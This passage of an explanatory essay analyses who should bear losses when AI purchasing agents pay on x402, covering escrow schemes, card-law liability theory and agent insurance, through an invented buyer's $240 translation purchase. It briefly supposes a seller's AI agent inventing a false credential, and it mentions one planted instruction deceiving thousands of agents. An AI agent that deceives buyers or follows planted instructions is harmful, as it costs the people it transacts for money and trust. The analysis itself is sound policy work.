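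If Maya lived in the EU and used such a wallet, she could therefore argue, as with a card, that she never consented to the €340 payment. The EU has gone further than the United States, but only for wallets that a company runs. The rules also don't make the company liable for Larkfield's false promise. And the authority wants wallet companies to apply strong customer authentication, so unattended purchases face the same obstacle as with cards.

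### How much money is involved?

The number of x402 payments is a poor measure of how many real purchases agents make. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) covers 136.7 million payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents, so Maya's $240 is roughly 740 times the average.

More than half of that value was fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Ling and colleagues traced only $187,861 to a service they could name. They put the upper limit for independent commerce at $20.3 million, because they couldn't identify most of the other recipients.

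*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, using data from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs. After removing suspicious flows, Hodge estimated that AI agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million in purchases, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The estimate may be too low because it classifies wallets as ordinary scripts if they keep paying the same price, which some agents also do.

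Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure for August, but it counts every payment with the same technical form, including those not made by agents. Nearly all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. According to Bitquery, agents paid about as much as a used car costs.

These counts don't measure losses from false profiles, because a blockchain records who paid whom but not whether the buyer got what it ordered. The known losses include thefts. In October 2025, an attacker took about $17,700 in USDC from more than 200 wallets whose owners had let a service called 402bridge move their tokens. The attacker then exchanged the USDC for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

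### Escrow for agents

In an escrow arrangement, a program on the blockchain would hold Maya's $240, then either pay Larkfield or return the money to her. Some agents already use escrow. Xiong and colleagues describe an escrow on Base that takes x402 payments and later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator.

The x402 project added an escrow scheme to its specifications in May 2026, based on the developer A1igator's proposal, *Add authCapture scheme specification* (2026). Under *Scheme: authCapture*, a designated party can release the money to the seller or return it to the buyer. For a limited time after a release, that party can also order a refund. If it does nothing by the deadline, the buyer can take the money back.

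The protection depends on who that party is. That party can be the facilitator, which may be working for Larkfield. Maya's agent also can't assume that a seller supports the scheme, since x402's *Payment Schemes* lists three other schemes but not this one.

### How would escrow decide whether a translation is "certified"?

A program can check that a file arrived, but it needs someone to supply evidence that a certified translator signed it. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose that every offer state who decides whether the seller has delivered. They work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and they haven't yet measured it in use.

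For some goods, the blockchain can confirm delivery. For shipped goods and travel, the operator's software signs a receipt based on the seller's records, and the buyer has about 24 hours to challenge it. For custom orders, the seller's own signed statement releases the money, with about 72 hours for a challenge. For freelance work and services that depend on quality, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

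Larkfield would probably prefer to call the translation a custom order, which would let it declare the job finished and get paid at once. If the office then took two weeks to reject the document, Maya's 72 hours would be over. She should insist on the last arrangement, in which an arbiter can decide. As with a mandate, checking the credential would require the translator's name and a professional register. The arbiter would also need the offer to define "certified", for example as having a credential that this office accepts. Since anyone can copy a name from a register, the arbiter would also need confirmation that this translator signed this document.

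The office's decision would be a simpler test, and it matches Larkfield's refund promise. But that test would be unfair to an honest translator if the office rejected the document because Maya had left out a page. The arbiter would also have to check that the rejection letter was genuine. If professional bodies gave their members digital signatures, software could settle most of this without an arbiter.

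### What Maya would recover under each arrangement

The table uses the original purchase, in which Larkfield delivered an uncertified machine translation for $240 and refused a refund. The deposit, installments and insurance terms are invented examples.

| Arrangement | Recovered or never paid | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary x402 payment | $0 | Larkfield would have to return the money voluntarily |
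| Escrow, released on Larkfield's word | $240 or $0 | Maya must challenge within 72 hours |
| Escrow, released by Maya or an arbiter | $240, minus any arbiter's fee | The arbiter must have the evidence |
| Payment on delivery | $240 or $0 | Her agent must notice the missing signature before paying |
| Staged payments: $80 with the order, $160 after the office accepts | $160 | Larkfield must agree to wait |
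| $1,000 deposit by Larkfield | Up to $240 | Someone must decide the claim, and enough of the deposit must be left |
| Insurance with a $50 deductible | $190 | The policy must cover false promises by sellers |

A seller's deposit protects each buyer less if the seller cheats many people. If Maya and nine other customers each lost $240 and split the $1,000 deposit equally, she would get only $100. Still, a deposit gives an unknown seller something to lose. Ling and colleagues found a median lifetime revenue of $3.96 among recipients in Coinbase's directory that had ever received a payment on Base, so most of them would lose very little money from a bad reputation.

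Payment on delivery and staged payments shift some of the risk to the seller. Maya could use a genuine translation and never pay what she owes, so an honest Larkfield might refuse these terms or charge more. Escrow is fairer to both sides, but somebody has to pay the arbiter. That may be worthwhile for a $240 translation, but it makes no sense for a 32-cent payment, where the practical remedy is to stop buying from that seller.

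Maya could also pay with a debit card funded with stablecoins, if Larkfield accepts cards. According to Eco, which sells stablecoin services, such cards carry the card network's usual chargeback rights. She could then dispute the charge over the false promise.

Escrow would also protect her from an impostor who delivered nothing, because she could take back the $240 after the deadline. It would do little about her own agent's mistakes. If the agent had misread an honest offer and ordered machine translation, an arbiter should release the money to Larkfield because it delivered what the agent ordered.

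## Who is best placed to prevent or absorb the loss?

Who is best placed to prevent a loss depends on what went wrong. The operator can most easily prevent a false profile, by telling the truth. If the operator has vanished, a directory is the next best candidate. The provider can usually prevent its agent's mistakes most easily. Banks and card networks can prevent less, but they can spread a loss over many customers. Existing law follows this pattern only loosely, because Maya's chances of a refund depend largely on how she paid.

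### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed replacing fault-based accident law with simpler rules of strict liability. The loss would fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimize three kinds of cost:

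- the harm itself, plus the cost of preventing it
- the burden of a badly spread loss, since losing $240 hurts one person more than losing 24 cents hurts each of a thousand people
- the cost of administering the rules.

In 1987, Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin developed a similar theory for consumer payments. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* lists their principles as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition. Loss imposition is about keeping down the cost of deciding who bears the loss. If a bank employee earning $50 an hour spends five hours finding out whether Maya was careless, the bank spends $250, which is more than her translation cost.

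Cooter and Rubin concluded that the bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank can reduce it. If the customer can also reduce it, they would split the loss between the two, with a low limit on the customer's share. Neither rule would depend on whether anyone was negligent.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 1 profile in 200 is false and each false profile costs the buyer $240, so the expected loss is $1.20 per purchase. A directory can check sellers for $0.10 per purchase and prevent 80% of the losses. Maya can prevent 90% by reviewing the profile herself, but each review takes $2 worth of her time.

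| Who checks? | Cost of checking | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss left | Total cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Directory | $0.10 | $0.96 | $0.24 | $0.34 |
| Maya | $2.00 | $1.08 | $0.12 | $2.12 |
| Both | $2.10 | $1.18 | $0.02 | $2.12 |

Maya's review catches more false profiles than the directory's check, but only the directory's check saves more than it costs. If the law leaves the loss with Maya, she has no good reason to spend $2 to save $1.08, and the directory has no reason to spend anything, so the total cost stays at $1.20. If the directory is liable, it will check, and the total cost falls to $0.34.

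In theory, Maya could pay the directory ten cents to do the check. But *Private Disordering* (Levitin, 2011) argues that payment systems have too many participants for such bargaining to work.

The answer depends on how many profiles are false. If only 1 in 2,000 is false, the directory's check saves 9.6 cents and costs 10 cents, so it would be slightly cheaper to stop checking and compensate the victims. Maya's review is worthwhile by itself only if more than about 1 profile in 108 is false. If the directory has already checked, that threshold rises to about 1 in 22.

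If 1 profile in 200 is false and the directory checks profiles, Maya's review is worth its cost only for purchases above about $2,200. This is a good reason for agents to ask for approval of large purchases and make small ones on their own.

Dishonest sellers may also learn to fool the directory with forged credentials. If its check stops 5% of the losses, it saves 6 cents for every 10 cents it costs. A weak check can increase losses if its badge attracts more dishonest sellers. If 1 profile in 50 becomes false and the check stops 20% of the losses, the remaining expected loss is $3.84 per purchase, more than three times what it was with no check.

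Finally, the check costs ten cents per purchase only if the seller makes many sales. If a directory spends $50 to check Larkfield once, that comes to $0.10 per purchase over 500 purchases, but $2.50 over 20. Few of today's sellers earn enough to justify the expense, so a deposit may make more sense for the rest.

### Why cardholders' liability is capped

The $50 limit on a credit card holder's liability fits Cooter and Rubin's theory well. The issuer can spread losses over millions of customers and improve its fraud detection, and it doesn't have to investigate whether the cardholder was careless. Bearing a small share of the loss gives the cardholder a reason to look after the card.

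The theory came after the limit, though, so it explains the rule better than it explains why Congress adopted it. It also fits other payment rules less well, such as the law on checks, which takes the customer's negligence into account. Facciolo cites Clayton Gillette, who examined three explanations for the difference between checks and cards and found none complete.

Critics object that people who bear almost no loss take less care. In *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, Douglass mentions a survey in which 60% of Canadians did not shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching. But a refund takes time and effort, and the customer may doubt that the bank will pay. According to Facciolo, Ronald Mann thinks such worries may be enough to keep customers careful. Douglass considers it unrealistic to raise cardholders' liability, because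 card networks need customers to feel safe.

### The chip-card liability shift

Card networks have used liability to make companies adopt better technology. Since October 1, 2015, Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* has placed the loss from a counterfeit card used in a US store on the issuer or the merchant, whichever has not adopted chip technology. If Maya's bank has given her a chip card but the shop can read only the magnetic stripe, the shop pays for fraud committed there with a counterfeit of her card.

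The rule is easy to apply because it depends on a fact that anyone can check. Wagman cites it as a model for agent payments. Under Wagman's proposal, companies would decide in advance who pays, based on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Insurers could then price the risk.

The results were less impressive than the idea. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the shift, though they expected the increase to fade as more merchants adopted chip readers. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that the rate of counterfeit fraud had not declined for debit cards on networks that send separate messages to authorize and settle a payment. Losses from in-person fraud had fallen for issuers but risen for merchants and cardholders. Chip cards still had magnetic stripes,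 which criminals could copy.

Before the shift, Levitin warned that card networks often put losses on the parties with the least bargaining power, even when those parties can do little to prevent fraud. Hayashi's findings are consistent with that warning but don't prove it, because fraud might have grown even more without chips. The law professors Cooper and Zywicki see the adoption of chips as an efficient response to more capable criminals. They add that a payment system shouldn't aim for zero fraud, since the last few cases would cost too much to prevent.

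A similar rule could settle Maya's $340 payment. Larkfield would bear the loss if the provider sent her signed $300 limit with the order and Larkfield ignored it, but the provider would bear it if it sent no limit. This rule would be much easier to apply than the law of apparent authority.

An older card program shows how a rule that shifts liability can fail. Visa and Mastercard once offered a password check for online purchases that moved liability for fraud from the merchant to the card issuer. Douglass reports that few issuers promoted it, since they would have paid for a system that increased their losses. Merchants that required the password annoyed their customers. Signed mandates could have the same problem if supporting them mainly brings new losses to the companies that must do it.

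### Objective standards for AI

Strict liability applies regardless of anyone's state of mind, but other areas of law depend on intention or carelessness, which are hard to find in software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) therefore proposes holding the people and companies behind the software to objective standards. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people responsible for it had acted reasonably.

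The law sometimes considers a person's actual state of mind to protect human freedom. For example, a speaker who fears being sued for an honest mistake may stay silent. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no such freedom to protect.

Ayres and Balkin describe three routes to liability:

- People answer for what AI does on their behalf, including the contracts it makes.
- Companies answer for careless design, training or supervision. A warning to users does not excuse a careless design.
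- Those who host a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

Nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with software. If a human assistant's order would have bound Maya, her AI agent's order should bind her too.

This approach would help her most against the provider. A court could ask whether a reasonable provider would have tested the agent on profiles that contain two similar offers, without having to ask why the agent confused two offers. She would still have to overcome the provider's contract terms and the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss.

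The detailed examples in the essay are about defamation and copyright. In one of them, Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users should verify what a language model tells them before publishing it, because the models made too many errors. Larkfield or the provider could argue by analogy that Maya should have checked the purchase. But Ayres and Balkin expected that duty to weaken as models improved, and an agent that needs constant checking is of little use.

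In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also attribute an AI's conduct to people, but they list factors for deciding when the law should treat that conduct as intentional. Their factors could matter if Larkfield's selling agent invented the certified translator without anyone knowing. Either approach might let Maya prove intent without showing that a person lied.

### Should careless users pay?

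The user knows things that nobody else does. Only Maya knew that the office required a certified translator, and it was easy for her to say so. If she had asked only for "a translation" and got one, she should bear the loss. She can also take a few seconds to set a price limit that applies to every later purchase.

The agent's user is poorly placed to prevent any loss that takes regular attention to spot. Facciolo recounts an internet post by someone who found that a pornography website had charged their parents' bank account $75 a month for five years without either parent noticing. An agent that makes hundreds of purchases would give its user far more charges to check.

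Some users would be reckless if someone else covered every loss. Making users pay a small fixed share, such as $25 per claim, would discourage this. If 1 profile in 200 is false, Maya would pay an average of 12.5 cents per purchase. That is too little to justify a $2 review, but it gives her a reason to choose a directory that checks its sellers. Users who turn off their agent's price limit could also bear the full cost of any resulting overspending. The provider's records would show whether the limit was off, so nobody would need to debate how careful the user had been.

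### What providers can prevent

A provider can fix a mistake once for all its users. Suppose its agent misreads 1 offer in 500, and each error costs $240. The average loss is 48 cents per purchase, too little for any one user to investigate. Over 100,000 purchases the losses total $48,000, so a $10,000 improvement that halves the errors would save $24,000. The provider also has the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

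FBT Gibbons also expects control over the agent's permissions to influence who pays. A provider with clear disclosures and detailed controls would be in a stronger position than one that encouraged broad delegation and disclaimed responsibility for the results. The firm suggests that some AI platforms may cover their agents' errors up to a limit to win users' trust.

If providers cover the loss, users will still pay for it through higher prices, but an extra 48 cents on every purchase is easier to bear than losing $240 on one.

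Small providers have a more serious objection. At the same error rate, a provider that handles 2,000 purchases a year would lose about $960, which it could probably afford. But a faulty update that misread 500 orders in one day would cost it $120,000 and could bankrupt it. Liability without insurance might therefore leave the market to a few large companies.

A liability cap and insurance would both help. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that providers back specific promises with a reserve of money. The user receives a signed record of the agent's actions, and a program on a blockchain pays from the reserve once someone has verified a breach. This would work well for a promise never to exceed a spending limit, but a promise to understand every offer would be much harder to verify.

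### Operators who vanish

The strongest case is for making the selling agent's operator bear the loss from a false profile. The operator wrote the profile, collected the money, and could easily have made the profile accurate. Even if its agent made an innocent mistake, the operator is better placed than Maya to correct it.

It is hard to collect from operators who disappear. Like many other writers on card fraud, Douglass assumes that nobody can recover the money from the criminal, so one of the innocent parties has to bear the loss.

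Making the software a legal person wouldn't solve the liability problem, because an AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question and replace. Having someone confirm the operator's identity, or take a deposit, before the first sale would be more useful.

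### Directories and banks

Before it lists a seller, a directory can take steps to prevent a loss and arrange to absorb one. But a directory facing unlimited liability might list only large, well-known companies and shut out honest newcomers. Lawmakers could limit its liability to the claims it marks as verified. A directory could then avoid liability by verifying nothing, but buying agents could favor directories that do verify, especially if the agents' providers bore the loss from unverified sellers.

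A directory that takes fees from sellers has a reason to approve them. Making it liable for false badges would at least encourage it to refuse the worst sellers.

Banks and card networks are well placed to absorb the losses that checks don't prevent. In the worked example, five of 1,000 purchases involve false profiles, and the directory's check stops four. The fifth costs $240, or 24 cents per purchase, which a bank could collect as a fee on agent payments. Customers who don't use agents wouldn't have to contribute.

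But a bank can't tell whether a translator is certified, and it didn't choose the agent. If it had to refund every mistake, it might block agents altogether. Pooling losses also works best when they are independent, but one planted instruction could deceive thousands of agents on the same day.

FBT Gibbons expects payment companies to bear the loss initially in many disputes but to resist becoming the "universal backstop". A reasonable compromise would be for the bank to refund Maya quickly and then recover the money from the operator, directory or provider that could have prevented the loss. That requires rules that bind all of them. Wagman doubts that private standards will provide such rules, because every company involved would prefer somebody else to pay.

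### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to compensate users without first deciding who was careless. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, both sides sign an agreement that defines the job, the test for success and the deadlines.

If the user risks only the fee, it stays in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreement. Maya's purchase from Larkfield fits this arrangement.

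When an agent needs control of a user's money before anyone can verify the result, an underwriter can insure the user for a premium and can require the agent's business to post collateral. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the $10 is lost through a covered failure, $1 comes from the collateral and the underwriter pays the other $9. If the user won't pay the premium or the business won't post collateral, a human must expressly accept the risk before the job can continue.

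This second arrangement might suit Maya and her own provider, since her buying agent controls up to $300 before she can judge the result. A policy could cover the loss from a misread offer, which card rules generally leave her to bear.

Hua and colleagues tested the insurance in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The underwriter sets the premium as follows:

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *M* the money at risk, *D* the collateral and *λ* the underwriter's margin. For a $240 job with a 15% chance of failure and $120 in collateral, the fair premium, with no margin, is $18. A 100% margin doubles it to $36. The required collateral rises with the estimated risk, and simulated businesses are less willing to post larger amounts. Simulated users buy insurance if they expect to lose more than the premium.

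| With accurate risk estimates | Fair premium | Doubled premium |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for which users chose insurance | 45% | 13% |
| Reduction in users' losses | 61% | 24% |
| Underwriter's final balance | −$1,412 | Positive |

The 61% figure overstates the benefit to users because the measure of their losses leaves out the premiums they paid. At a fair premium, users as a group pay the underwriter about as much as it pays them. They still benefit from the businesses' collateral and from replacing an occasional large loss with a small regular cost.

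By the same formula, an underwriter that charges a fair premium should break even on average, so its deficit was probably bad luck with a few large claims. An insurer still needs a margin to absorb such losses, and a 10% margin was enough to keep the balance positive.

Poor estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter failed to recognize any risk, it charged nothing for insurance, users insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt.

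The simulation tests the mechanism, and its failure rates aren't meant to match real ones. They average 15%, 30 times the rate of false profiles in the worked example above. The simulation also assumes that failures are independent and that everyone learns the true outcome, which would be optimistic for a dispute over a translator's credentials.

Hua and colleagues consider pricing the risk the main obstacle. Hua's co-author Chandler Fang, founder of the startup t54, told Lichtenberg (*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, 2026) that the paper was a first step and that more specific risk models should follow. Maya's premium would depend heavily on those models. Without collateral, the fair premium on a $240 purchase would be 48 cents if her agent misread 1 offer in 500, but $12 if it misread 1 in 20.
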